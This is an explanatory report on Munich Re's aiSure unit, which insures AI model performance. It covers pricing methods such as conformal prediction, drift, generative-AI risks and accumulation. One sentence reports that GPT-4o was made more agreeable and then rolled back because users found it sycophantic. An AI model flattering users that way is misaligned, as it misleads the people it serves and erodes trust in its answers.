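# Munich Re's aiSure unit and Michael Berger on insuring AI risk

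## What is aiSure, and who built and runs it?

aiSure is insurance that pays when an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs worse than promised. Insure AI, a team at the German reinsurer Munich Re, sells it to companies that build AI models and to companies that use them.

Even a model that is nearly always right can make enough mistakes to cost money. In an interview for *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter on the team who decides which risks to insure and at what price, gave the example of a model whose answers are 99.5% certain to be right. A bank that runs a million card payments through such a model can expect about 5,000 mistakes. Better engineering can reduce that number but cannot bring it to zero, because the model works from probabilities. Dennis Bertram of Mosaic, an insurer that works with Munich Re, said in The Royal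 Gazette's *Insurer rolls out cover for AI lapses* that when an AI tool falls short, "someone absorbs that loss".

Many buyers also want the cover to help them win customers. Bärnreuther said that most of the team's business comes from AI vendors, usually start-ups whose products may be good but whose names are unknown. He compared the cover to the seal that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, puts on construction projects, except that Munich Re also pays if its seal turns out to be wrong. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a set of slides for a Casualty Actuarial Society seminar, lists "Trust & Sales" as the goal of the vendors' version.

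### The insurance terms

An insurance buyer pays a premium, and in return the insurer covers a possible loss up to a limit. If the limit is €15 million and the loss is €20 million, the buyer still bears €5 million. The trigger is the event or measurement that makes the policy pay, such as a fire in fire insurance. In aiSure, it is either a single error by the model or an error rate that crosses an agreed threshold, whatever the reason, as Michael Berger, then the head of the team, explained in Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger* (2024). A claim therefore doesn't require proof that the data scientists were careless.

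Policies also differ in whose loss they cover. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a car manufacturer that uses AI for the last quality check before its cars leave for the showroom. If the model lets too many bad cars through, the manufacturer loses money, and a policy can cover that loss. An employer that screens job applications with a model might instead be sued by rejected applicants who allege discrimination. Liability insurance would cover what the employer legally owes the applicants for the harm they suffered.

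The vendors' version of aiSure is an unusual kind of liability insurance. A company that sells a fraud-detection model, for example, gives its customers a performance guarantee, which is a promise to compensate them if the model falls short of a stated level of performance. If it does, the customer suffers the loss and the vendor owes compensation under the guarantee, so no court has to find anyone at fault. Munich Re then reimburses the vendor.

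The product names only loosely follow this division. aiSure began as the insurance behind vendors' guarantees, and Munich Re's *aiSelf* introduced a second product for companies that use AI models, built in-house or purchased, in their own business. The current product page, Munich Re's *aiSure™*, lists guarantees, buyers' own losses, and legal liabilities such as discrimination claims all under the aiSure name.

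Munich Re has been a reinsurer since 1880. A reinsurer insures other insurers, taking part of their premiums and bearing part of their losses in return. Munich Re also sells policies to software start-ups, partly because its group owns primary insurers, which sell to the public and to ordinary businesses. Berger said in 2024 that his team worked mainly through those insurers. One of them, Great Lakes Insurance SE, insures an AI tool from the company Sustaind that tracks changes in regulation.

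Reinsurance and Insure AI's business also resemble each other on paper. Prosiegel, who led the underwriting of AI risks in North America, compared the risk that claims on a portfolio of policies will take a larger share of the premiums than expected, which a reinsurer covers, with the risk that a portfolio of predictions will contain more errors than expected, which Insure AI covers. Berger drew the same comparison in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*. The arithmetic is similar, but reinsurers usually have years of claims to work from, and there is little more than test results to go on when insuring a new model.

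### From one fraud model to a team

Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. Reuters' *Affirmative AI insurers expand their offerings* (2025) counts the company among the first to offer AI-specific cover. Banham (2022) writes in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* that aiSure came out at the end of 2018 but "found few takers".

Berger told Computer Weekly that the team insured its first large language model in 2019, which was three years before ChatGPT was released. He did not name the client or the model's task. Language models in 2019 could do very little of what later chatbots can, so the date is evidence that the team started early, but not that it has long experience with the systems companies now use.

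Demand grew as more companies used machine learning, and Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team to expand aiSure and develop further policies. Banham dates the team to 2021, but according to Munich Re's own material it has underwritten AI performance since 2018, and Berger spoke of "my team" in the same way. A smaller group probably wrote the early policies before Munich Re gave the work its own unit.

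Banham's article appeared on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The range of cover widened quickly after that. By June 2023 Prosiegel was presenting insurance for companies' own losses alongside the vendors' guarantees. Early in 2024 Berger said the team was working with clients on covers for copyright infringement and discrimination. Reuters reported that by 2025 Munich Re was insuring businesses against financial and liability risks from the AI they use.

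By then, aiSure had competitors. Armilla AI, which had started out evaluating other companies' models, launched insured performance guarantees in late 2023, backed by Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer. Another start-up, Testudo, planned to insure companies that deploy AI.

It is less clear how much sales grew along with the product range. Berger called AI insurance a strong area of growth in both of his 2024 interviews. Michael von Gablenz, who later took over the team, said in Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance* that only a few firms were trying AI in critical functions in 2018, and that the practice is now mainstream. Both men were selling the product, and wide use of AI does not necessarily mean that many firms buy insurance for it. Bärnreuther was more guarded in October 2025, seven years after the first policy, when he said that the team still examined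 every case individually and was "not yet in a really production mode". IT security was by far its largest field, with renewable energy second, and policies ran for one year. Reuters described the whole market as in a phase of "rapid prototyping". Munich Re's *Beyond the AI hype*, which announced a client seminar planned for October 2026, called affirmative cover (insurance whose wording expressly includes a given AI loss) "still sparse".

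The named customers work in different fields. LiveEO uses satellite images to detect deforestation for companies that must comply with European Union deforestation rules. MKIII sells credit unions a model for making loan decisions. Barkr values luxury goods used as collateral and promises to pay the difference if its valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers that promise. SeismicAI makes an earthquake warning system. Most of these models have a narrow job, and their errors are fairly easy to recognise.

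### The Mosaic partnership

In his 2024 interview with Risk & Insurance, Berger said that the team was also open to working as a reinsurer, behind other companies' policies. It did so in late February 2026, when Mosaic, a specialist insurer based in Bermuda, launched a policy for AI developers and vendors together with Munich Re. The policy offers up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars as initial cover, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026).

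Mosaic underwrites and markets the policy through its cyber insurance specialists, and Munich Re supplies analysis and technical expertise. Von Gablenz described the deal as bringing aiSure's experience "to the reinsurance side". The published accounts do not give Munich Re's share of each loss.

The new policy supplements two older kinds of insurance that a technology company probably already has. Cyber insurance covers attacks and data breaches, and technology errors and omissions insurance covers professional mistakes, such as negligent deployment of a system. Neither is designed for a model that gives too many wrong answers even though it was properly installed and nobody attacked it. Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at Mosaic, said the underwriters focus more on the model and how customers use its output than on the customer's industry.

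Mosaic appeals to Munich Re because its sales force and network of brokers can reach more clients, whereas a small team that studies each model by hand can write only so many policies. It is less clear how well the team's work will transfer to Mosaic. Bärnreuther thought the team's special strength was that its data scientists could talk directly to the client's, and cyber underwriters are not usually trained in data science. Munich Re's expertise is presumably meant to fill that gap.

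Besides Mosaic, aiSure's outside partners include iTOO, which sells it in South Africa. Munich Re also lists Instnt's fraud-loss programme as one it reinsures.

### Michael Berger and the change of leadership

Berger was the team's public voice for years. Mplify's speaker biography, *Michael Berger*, lists a doctorate in finance and a master's in business administration from the Bundeswehr University Munich, a master's in information and data science from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in philosophy from Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Before working on AI, he designed unusual insurance and reinsurance contracts for corporate clients at Munich Re in Munich and London. He moved to Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley, in 2016, two years before the first AI policy.

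Berger led a team based half in the United States and half in Munich. Its main markets were the US, Europe and Israel, where he saw demand from companies that build fraud-detection and cybersecurity models. The team also received enquiries from India and Japan.

According to Urosevic's *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*, Berger said he recruited researchers with doctorates in mathematics and statistics straight from universities, and described joint work with Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley. He did so because the usual assumptions of actuaries (the mathematicians who price insurance) do not hold for risks such as AI errors. Most of the team's method is based on his argument that insurers can set a price without waiting for a history of claims, since developers test their models anyway and the test results carry information about future errors.

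Berger made these remarks at the National Insurance Conference of Canada. The conference programme, NICC (2025), lists him as "Head of AI Insurance, Munich Re" on a panel on 18 September 2025. The Royal Gazette named von Gablenz as head of Insure AI on 26 February 2026, so the change happened in the five months between. Munich Re appears to have published neither the date of the handover nor a reason for it, and Berger's present post is not documented.

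Von Gablenz has worked on AI risk and insurance since 2018. Munich Re lists him in Palo Alto, where Berger also worked. The research he describes, with partners including Oxford and Stanford, continues the programme Berger set up.

### How large is the business?

Munich Re does not publish aiSure's premiums, the number of policies it has sold or the claims it has paid. In 2024, Risk & Insurance asked Berger to quantify the market's capacity, the amount of risk insurers are willing to take on. He gave no number, but said Munich Re was the leader among very few insurers with a dedicated product.

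Munich Re's *Group Annual Report 2025* lists insurance revenue of €60.4 billion and a net result of €6.1 billion in its key figures, with no separate line for AI. Even a full €15 million payout on a Mosaic policy would equal only about one four-thousandth of that revenue. AI insurance could grow many times over, or make heavy losses for a while, without visibly affecting the group's results.

Claims have occurred. Berger described one from a fraud-detection model that by chance received a run of unusually hard cases, and another from a client whose data changed faster than the client could retrain its model. Bärnreuther mentioned "several small losses" on a card-fraud model during the Covid pandemic, which may be the second of Berger's cases. Neither gave an amount. A few small losses in seven years might mean that the team chooses good models or that it has insured few of them. An outsider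 cannot tell which without knowing the number of policies.

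## How does the cover work, and how can a model's failure be priced?

A vendor that wants Munich Re to insure its model's performance first chooses a performance measure and a threshold that it will promise the model meets. Both differ from client to client. Bertram gave examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A property valuation model might have to come within 10% of the final sale price, a quality-control system might have to find 95% of defects, and a fraud detector might have to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. The policy then uses the threshold the vendor promised.

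Munich Re next examines the model. The vendor answers written questions about what the model does and how the vendor measures its performance, and then the data scientists on both sides talk. Munich Re says its team first checks how the vendor builds and maintains the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data or poor monitoring, and then uses records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. Prosiegel listed what the team looks for in those records, including the results of stress tests and any variation over time or between subsets of the data. Variation between subsets matters because an average can hide poor performance on some of them. A fraud detector that catches 98% of fraud overall might catch 99% on domestic payments and only 80% on foreign ones, so it would serve a customer with mostly foreign payments badly.

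If the team is satisfied, it quotes a premium and the vendor gives its customers the guarantee. The premium is lower for a better and more stable model and higher for a stricter promise. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger about one client, a start-up that finds faults in solar panels, which guarantees that it will detect every fault and raise no false alarms. No statistical model can do that forever, so in practice the guarantee means that the customer is paid for each mistake.

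Once the model is in use, the parties compare its predictions with what happened. A customer that finds a shortfall reports it to the vendor with proof. The vendor pays the customer, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor on the same proof, without anyone having to show negligence.

Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* describes the Mosaic version as "indemnity-based" but "parametric-like". Indemnity insurance pays for the customer's actual loss. Parametric insurance pays a preset sum when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as a wind speed in a storm policy. The Mosaic policy uses a measured trigger but compensates the customer for a real loss. According to the companies' press release, claims can therefore be settled quickly, without long investigations.

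That is plausible where the right answer comes quickly and at little cost, as when a cardholder disputes a payment. It is less obvious for TWAICE, which predicts the health of electric-car batteries from data. Under its guarantee, a customer receives eight times the fee it paid TWAICE for a battery if the prediction is off by more than 2%. Berger told Carrier Management (2022) that manufacturers otherwise have to remove the battery and test it by hand, which is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. A customer that suspects an error presumably needs the same test to prove it.

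The Royal Gazette reports the limit of the Mosaic policy as €15 million, and Business Insurance reports it as $15 million. Both fit the release, which gives the same figure in each currency. Insurance Edge's *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026) reproduces the release almost word for word. Munich Re advertises flexible limits for the cover it arranges itself.

### Two guarantees in use

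Barkr, the company that values luxury goods used as collateral, now also values computer chips under the name Barker. *USD.AI & Barker launch insured GPU loan coverage backed by Munich Re* (Musselwhite, 2026) describes Barker's agreement with USD.AI, a lending platform whose loans are secured on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Barker's model predicts what the chips would sell for. If a borrower defaults and the lender has to sell the chips for less than predicted, Barker's warranty covers the difference, and Munich Re reinsures the warranty in full through Great Lakes Insurance SE. For example, if Barker values the chips at $1 million and they sell for $800,000, the warranty covers the $200,000 difference.

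This guarantee is easy to check because a sale produces a price. But it applies only after a default, so a wrong valuation can go unnoticed as long as the borrower keeps paying.

BforeAI sells software that predicts which internet domains criminals will use for attacks. Under its *PreCrime™ Guarantee*, the company promises customers up to ten times the yearly value of their contract if an attack succeeds because the software failed. BforeAI (2024) said that its insurance partner had spent nine months checking the model's performance against the company's sales claims.

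BforeAI advertises the guarantee as having no fine print and no claims adjusters, but the customer still has to submit proof of loss. Someone also has to establish that the attack got through because of a wrong prediction and not, for example, because an employee gave away a password. With the cap, a customer that pays €50,000 a year can recover at most €500,000, even if the attack costs it several million. This makes the guarantee less valuable to the customer but much easier to insure, since Munich Re can calculate its largest possible loss from the vendor's list of contracts.

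### Insuring a company's own model

aiSelf has no vendor's guarantee in the middle, so the policy itself has to define what counts as a failure. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a regional bank that makes mortgage loans. The bank has always paid valuers to inspect properties, and its professional indemnity insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work, protected it if they set a value too high. It now wants its own AI models to do the valuing. Munich Re reviews the models and agrees to cover the bank's financial losses if the AI makes a mistake "that a human valuer would not have made".

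That condition is harder to apply than a threshold. After a loan goes bad, somebody has to decide what value a competent valuer would have put on a house that no valuer visited, and valuers often disagree. A real contract would probably need a condition that is easier to measure, such as a valuation that exceeds an independent appraisal by an agreed percentage.

Bärnreuther mentioned a company whose model kept overvaluing houses after prices had dropped, which cost it more than $300 million. Human valuers also tend to rely on recent sales and might have been late to notice the drop. If so, a bank in that position could suffer a large loss from its AI that a policy with the condition in Munich Re's example would not cover.

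### What the premium has to pay for

In a hypothetical case, a vendor guarantees that its model will make errors in at most 5% of 1,000 decisions, and promises to pay its customer €5,000 for each error beyond that. The model makes 70 errors, 20 more than the 50 allowed, so the vendor owes the customer €100,000. Munich Re reimburses the vendor, up to the limit of the policy.

Suppose the model's true error rate stays at 3% and one error doesn't make another more likely. The observed error rate over a period of 1,000 decisions will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of the square root of 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000, or about 0.54 percentage points. The 5% threshold is two percentage points above the true rate, or nearly four standard deviations, so the model would breach the guarantee only about once in 4,000 such periods.

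The picture changes quickly if the true rate is higher:

| True error rate | Chance of a breach | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.02% | €3 |
| 4% | 5% | €820 |
| 5% | 46% | €13,700 |
| 7% | 99% | €100,000 |

Bad luck therefore costs the insurer almost nothing when the model is as good as it looks. The main risk is that the 3% figure was wrong from the start or stops being true. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that the true rate is 7%, the average payout rises from €3 to about €5,000, nearly all of it from the 7% case.

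The other assumption, that errors are independent, is also doubtful. Munich Re points out that an AI model keeps repeating a mistake until someone finds and corrects it. Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of decisions would raise the standard deviation in the example from 0.54 to about 1.8 points, and a breach would no longer be rare. More decisions would hardly help, because the standard deviation could never fall below 1.7 points. This may be what Berger meant when he said, as Urosevic reports, that the law of large numbers doesn't hold for AI errors. That law lets an insurer with many separate policies predict its total losses fairly well. Barker's GPU valuations have the same weakness, since a new generation of chips could lower the price of every older one at once.

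Berger explained the pricing in similar terms in a podcast for Siemens, *Insuring AI on the factory floor*. The team tries to estimate the probability that a model will fall short of its promised performance, using statistically valid tests. His example was Augury, which diagnoses faults in machines from data such as vibration and temperature. If Augury misses a failure that its warranty covers, Munich Re pays to repair or replace the machine, so the price depends largely on how often Augury will miss one. For the statistics, Berger pointed to conformal inference, a method that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley have helped develop.

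### Conformal prediction in reverse

Berger co-wrote *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), which applies this method, also called conformal prediction, to the insurer's problem. The paper deals with models that predict a number, such as the health of a battery or the dose of a medicine.

Conformal prediction normally starts with a probability and produces a range. A data scientist sets aside some cases not used in training, has the model predict them, and sorts the errors by size. If about 95% of the errors are no larger than 8, then a range of 8 on either side of a new prediction should contain the true value about 95% of the time. The method assumes only that the new case comes from the same source as the ones set aside, not that the errors follow a bell curve. The new case's error is then equally likely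 to fall anywhere in the ranking, whatever kind of model made the prediction.

An insurer has the opposite problem. The contract already sets the range, such as 2% either side of the predicted battery health, and the insurer wants the probability that the true value falls outside it. Singh and colleagues therefore find the widest conformal range that fits inside the contract's tolerance and use the failure probability for that range.

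In the simplest case, if k of the n cases set aside had errors larger than the tolerance, the estimated chance of failure is (k + 1) / (n + 1). The added 1s count the new case as a failure, to be safe. With 999 cases and 29 large errors, the estimate is 30 / 1,000, or 3%.

On average, this estimate is never below the true chance of failure. If that chance is p, k will average n × p, so the estimate will average (np + 1) / (n + 1), which is at least p because p cannot be more than 1. The paper's formula for this simple case leaves out the added 1 in the numerator, although its general formula implies it. Without that 1, the estimate in the example would be 2.9%, and the average would be slightly below the true risk. The difference is tiny with 999 cases, but with 99 cases and two large errors, the estimate would be 2% instead of 3%.

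The proof holds on average over many possible sets of test cases, but a vendor brings only one set, which may happen to contain unusually few failures. Singh and colleagues criticise an earlier method for treating the figure from a single set as a safe bound. If the true rate is 3% and the vendor tests 999 cases, the estimate will be below 3% about 40% of the time. An insurer that wanted to be at least 95% sure of not underestimating this model's risk would need a more cautious formula, and a standard one gives about 3.9% for the same data.

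Because Munich Re insures many models, it might not mind estimates that are too low for some clients and too high for others. The errors could cancel out, but only if the clients are a fair sample. Vendors that happened to do well in testing are more likely to offer a bold guarantee and seek insurance, so the estimates for them would be too low more often than the theory suggests.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they could work out the true failure rate very accurately. They generated a target number from two inputs plus random noise. The target averaged about 85, and they counted a prediction as a failure if it was off by more than 10. They tried four kinds of model, from a simple linear regression that predicted poorly to a polynomial regression that predicted well, on datasets of 100 to 1,000 points, with 100 trials of each combination. In every combination,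 the average estimate was at least as high as the true failure rate.

The versions of the method differed in how reliable a single estimate was. The simplest version uses one part of the data to train the model and the other to measure its errors, and its results varied most from trial to trial. A version called jackknife+ retrains the model many times, leaving out a different case each time, so that it can use all of the data for both purposes. Its estimates were closest to the true failure rate, but its mathematical guarantee is weaker. In theory, the true rate could be twice the estimate, although nothing like that happened in the simulations.

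Many of aiSure's clients use models that sort cases into categories, such as fraudulent or genuine payments, instead of predicting a number. Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, extended the method to such models and tested it on five collections of real images. Fitting a range inside the tolerance, as before, made the estimates far too pessimistic, so they used the smallest set of categories that contained the model's answer. They report that the results were still accurate and conservative, but they could not say whether theory guarantees this. Von Gablenz told Munich Re that conformal prediction can "statistically bound" the failure probability of models, including those that choose among several categories, which is a stronger claim than the paper proves for those models.

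### When the world changes

All of this assumes that the future resembles the test data, and Prosiegel's slides describe two ways it might not. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a loan model developed on older borrowers might be used to assess mostly younger ones, although borrowers of each type repay as reliably as before. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, so a borrower who would have repaid last year now defaults.

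An insurer can partly correct for covariate shift by reweighting the test data. If younger borrowers are three times as common in the new setting as in the test data, the insurer can count each young borrower in the test data three times as heavily. Singh and colleagues built such weights into their method. It needs only a sample of inputs from the new setting, without the correct answers, so an insurer could in principle adjust the estimate for a new customer before the model has made any decisions there.

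They tested this too, with 1,000 data points and a shift that they made gradually stronger. When the shift was small, no version of the method underestimated the risk on average. When it was strong, all but the weighted versions did. The weighted estimates then varied widely from trial to trial, however, which is awkward for an insurer that has to quote one price.

The test was easier than real use because the researchers knew exactly how the inputs had shifted. An insurer would have to estimate the shift and could get it wrong. Weighting also requires that every kind of input in the new setting had some chance of appearing in the old data, so it cannot help with an entirely new kind of borrower or attack.

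Concept drift is a harder problem, and the method doesn't handle it. Bärnreuther's account of the card-fraud losses during the pandemic shows why. The model had learned that a hotel booking made at short notice was a good sign of fraud. During the lockdowns, ordinary customers began booking at short notice too, so the sign became unreliable. The model flagged more legitimate bookings and missed more fraud, and the client couldn't retrain it fast enough. Giving more weight to old short-notice bookings would have made things worse, because most of them had been labelled when short notice did suggest fraud.

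Yet drift is a large part of what Munich Re insures against. It advertised aiSelf as cover for the "drift of machine learning models", and the insurance behind MKIII's loan model includes losses from shifts in borrowers' behaviour. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions, and called drift the main use of aiSure. They did not examine signed contracts, so the policies may define drift more narrowly than the advertising does. Singh and colleagues leave sudden and arbitrary changes to future work. They name finance, the field in which several of aiSure's clients work, as one where such changes happen.

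For this part of the risk, the team appears to rely on judgement and on the terms of the contract. Bärnreuther said the team looks at how a client monitors its model and how quickly the client could retrain and replace it if something like Covid happened again. Because policies last a year, Munich Re can raise the price or refuse to renew before a gradual decline becomes very expensive. A short policy gives it little protection against a sudden change like the one that affected the fraud model.

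It is hard to tell how much the published mathematics affects the premiums. Von Gablenz said the team uses its research to develop its pricing, and Munich Re says it has methods that can price a model's performance risk automatically and in real time. But the 2023 paper gives only a probability of failure, with no premium, no allowance for drift and no example of a policy priced with the method. Berger's claim that insurers can price AI without a history of claims is therefore strongest for a model's error rate on the day of the test. It is weaker for the chance that the rate will change during the following year, which even a very large test cannot measure if all its data come from before the change.

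## Which failures of generative AI does the team think can be insured?

Pricing insurance for a model from its test results requires someone to mark the model's answers. That is fairly easy for a fraud detector, because each payment turns out to be either fraudulent or genuine. Generative AI produces new text, images or computer code, which are harder to mark. For example, two good summaries of the same report might not have a sentence in common.

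In Munich Re's 2024 white paper, *Insuring Generative AI*, the team said it was ready to cover hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact) and harmful content such as hate speech if the vendor met certain conditions. It considered bias insurable but more difficult to cover. Copyright infringement and leaks of private data were harder still because the law was unsettled, and the team did not insure environmental damage.

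Berger said in an interview that, as a general rule, Munich Re will not insure a model if the developer's tests are not good enough to estimate the probability of an error (Willard, 2024, *AI brings systematic accumulation risk potential towards portfolios*).

### Hallucinations

Berger told Risk & Insurance that a hallucination is "just an error", the kind of risk his team had insured since 2018. He meant cases where the user asks for a correct answer, so an invented detail in a short story would not count. He added in Computer Weekly that generative models need more detailed analysis than older ones.

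Munich Re wants the vendor to start by narrowing the task. Suppose an airline wants cover for a chatbot that answers questions about refunds. The policy would apply only to that task, and the vendor would specify which questions the chatbot accepts. The parties would then define a false answer, perhaps as one that contradicts the airline's written refund rules, and agree on a threshold, such as false answers to 1% of questions. The vendor would test the chatbot on a representative sample of questions. Much like a policy for a fraud detector, the policy would pay if the chatbot's answers cause damage and its rate of false answers is above the threshold.

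Berger explained in Emerj's *AI Regulation and Risk Management in 2024* that vendors can reduce errors with guardrails, which are separate models that filter out false or defamatory answers. But a low error rate does not rule out a single expensive error. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger about an airline chatbot that promised a passenger a discount against the airline's rules. The passenger sued and won about €500. One such promise in 1,000 answers would not breach a 1% threshold, so under the policy above the airline would bear the loss. If the chatbot made the same promise to 100,000 customers, the number Bärnreuther suggested, the cost would be €50 million. This equals the maximum the team offered for one model in 2024, when Berger told Insurance Business that its limits started at €5 million.

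The refund chatbot is easy to check because the airline has written rules to compare its answers against. For more open-ended answers, Munich Re suggests comparing meaning instead of wording. A computer can turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an answer could count as correct if its numbers are close enough to those of a good answer. But a sentence and its opposite can have very similar numbers, which is a problem in a contract, where one "not" can reverse the meaning of a clause. In medicine and law, the test data may also be too sensitive to share. Munich Re would then rely on continuous testing, with people judging the answers, and would have less information when it sets the first premium.

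Munich Re wanted to insure one task at a time because the models' abilities were uneven. Its example was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of an American graduate admissions test but did considerably worse on the quantitative part and could not solve complex problems in programming contests. Those weaknesses are out of date, but insuring one task at a time still makes sense because models' capabilities have grown faster than their consistency and robustness, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

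The white paper treats harmful content the same way as hallucinations, which is less convincing. People who want hate speech or bomb-making instructions from a model will try different prompts until one works. The model's failure rate on ordinary questions gives an insurer little evidence of how often they will succeed.

Most generative applications also depend on a foundation model, a large general model such as GPT or Claude on which developers build many products. The provider can change the model without asking those developers. Munich Re cited research from 2023 in which GPT-4's performance had fallen significantly over time. Trout and colleagues cite a case from 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic.

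If a foundation model gets worse, Munich Re would pause the cover, change the promised threshold or charge more. All three protect the insurer, but a pause would leave the vendor uninsured when it most needs insurance. The vendor and its customers would therefore bear some of the drift risk that Munich Re covers for older kinds of model.

### Bias

To insure a model against discrimination claims, the insurer and the client first have to choose a measure of fairness. Berger's team then counts a poor result on that measure as an error, so it can use its existing pricing methods. The parties also have to decide which groups to protect and how large a difference between them to tolerate, since some difference will arise by chance and reducing it may make the model less accurate.

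The choice of fairness measure matters because a model often cannot satisfy two at once. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay it. A model that makes no mistakes approves 80 and 50, so its error rates are equal but its approval rates are not. To approve 65 from each group, it would have to reject 15 people in the first who would repay and lend to 15 in the second who would not. Munich Re calls fairness measures "mutually exclusive", which is a little too strong, because the conflict here would disappear if both groups repaid equally often.

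It is even less clear what to measure in generated images. Berger described a Washington Post experiment in which a model mostly drew Asian or Black people when asked for people at social services, and drew a white man when asked for a "productive person". An insurer could count how often each group appears in 1,000 such pictures, but someone would still have to decide the right proportions.

A court might not accept the chosen measure. Munich Re acknowledges that a model's user can lose a discrimination case even if the model does well on that measure. If the policy pays only when the measure is breached, the user has no cover for that judgment. If it pays whatever the court awards, the insurer can no longer estimate its losses well from its tests. Munich Re hoped that court decisions would gradually narrow the gap between the measure and what courts accept. It also expected class actions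 to be the norm, so one biased model could produce a very large claim.

### Private data and copyright

A model can reveal private information from its training data. One way to estimate the risk is to simulate many attacks on the model and count how many succeed, although this only measures attacks the testers thought of. Another is to train the model with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any one person's data. In its standard form, it guarantees that including a person's record makes any given result at most e^ε times as likely as without that record. If ε is 0.1, the increase is at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model.

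The law defines private data much more broadly. The white paper mentions a woman who sued Netflix in 2009, alleging that viewing data it had released for a contest could reveal that she was a lesbian, even though Netflix had tried to anonymize the data. Whether data identify someone depends partly on what other people already know, and no test of a model can fully measure that. Munich Re would therefore need the client to agree to a narrower definition of a privacy violation than the legal one.

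The team's approach to copyright is similar. Near access-freeness, a training technique, compares a model with one that has never seen a protected work. If the first model is at most twice as likely as the second to produce any given image, and the second would produce a near copy once in a million attempts, the first would do so at most twice in a million. Berger told Willard that Munich Re could insure copyright risk if the developer used statistical techniques that let the team estimate the probability of a near copy with confidence.

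Few developers are likely to retrain a large model to get insurance. For other models, Munich Re would run a representative sample of prompts and count the outputs that are too similar to protected works. The count depends on the measure of similarity and the threshold, and nobody knew in 2024 which measure a judge would accept. Testing outputs also doesn't show whether the developer was allowed to train on the works, which Berger treated as a separate risk.

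By October 2025, Bärnreuther could describe how the cover would work. The team would estimate the probability of infringement, and the policy would pay for the loss and the lawyers' fees. But he said data on infringement could be hard to obtain, and he named copyright as one of the areas where he was "hoping" for growth. The team had probably not sold much of this cover by then.

### Prompts that produce fewer copies

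Members of the team have also looked for cheaper ways to reduce the copyright risk. *Safer Prompts* (Reißinger, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether rewording the request to an image model makes it copy less. Two of the paper's four authors work at Munich Re and two at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich.

They took 5,000 captions from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2, an image model, and had the model generate an image for each. They measured how similar each image was to the training images and kept the 67 captions whose images scored above 0.85, a level they treated as a high risk of infringement. For each of these captions, they then generated 75 new images with each of four kinds of prompt, or 5,025 images per kind.

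| Prompt | Images above 0.85 | Share of 5,025 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 2,082 | 41.4% |
| Caption with a list of things to leave out | 1,751 | 34.8% |
| Caption with a detailed request for originality | 1,026 | 20.4% |
| Chain-of-thought | 484 | 9.6% |

(The paper's text gives 20,100 as the base for the 41.4%, but that is the total for all four prompts.)

Chain-of-thought prompting normally asks a language model to work through a problem in steps. Here the prompt was a four-step instruction to draw something original and then check the result. An image model like Stable Diffusion 2 doesn't reason through such steps, so the extra words probably only steered it towards different pictures. The instruction still cut the number of close matches by 77%. But the pictures scored lower on an automated measure of attractiveness, and higher-scoring pictures tended to be closer to the training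 images.

The researchers chose captions that had already produced a close match, so 41.4% is not a typical rate of copying. They also compared the generated images with only 12 million of the model's 2.3 billion training images, so they could have missed copies of the rest.

A similarity score also cannot establish whether an image infringes copyright. One of the paper's examples, Van Gogh's *Café Terrace at Night*, is long out of copyright, so even a perfect copy would not infringe. A drawing of a cartoon character, however, may infringe even if the pose is entirely new. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz, all of Munich Re, therefore had people judge images of 50 characters for *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025). On two larger models, the best combinations of methods reduced the share judged infringing from 66–78% to 2–4%, although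 some methods occasionally avoided infringement by leaving the character out.

### Many losses at once

Even if the team estimates each client's risk correctly, it can lose a lot of money if many clients have losses at the same time. Insurers call this accumulation. Suppose an insurer sells 100 policies, each with a 1% chance of a €10 million loss in a given year. It will pay €10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, it will pay €50 million or more only about once in 300 years. If the insured models all fail together, the average is still €10 million, but about once in a century the insurer owes €1 billion.

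Independence is one of six criteria that Leung and colleagues used to judge whether AI risks are insurable. They concluded that hallucination and drift meet all six. The failure of a foundation model that many companies use does not meet them all, because those companies would have losses at the same time, the total has no clear maximum, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

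Berger made the same argument about independence at the Canadian conference that Urosevic covered, saying that if one model misses something, others built on the same foundation model could miss it too. Bärnreuther's example was an update that improves a foundation model overall but makes it more likely to infringe copyright, which would raise the risk on every copyright policy at once. He also pointed out that a new method of attack could defeat several fraud or security models at the same time, whether or not they share a foundation model.

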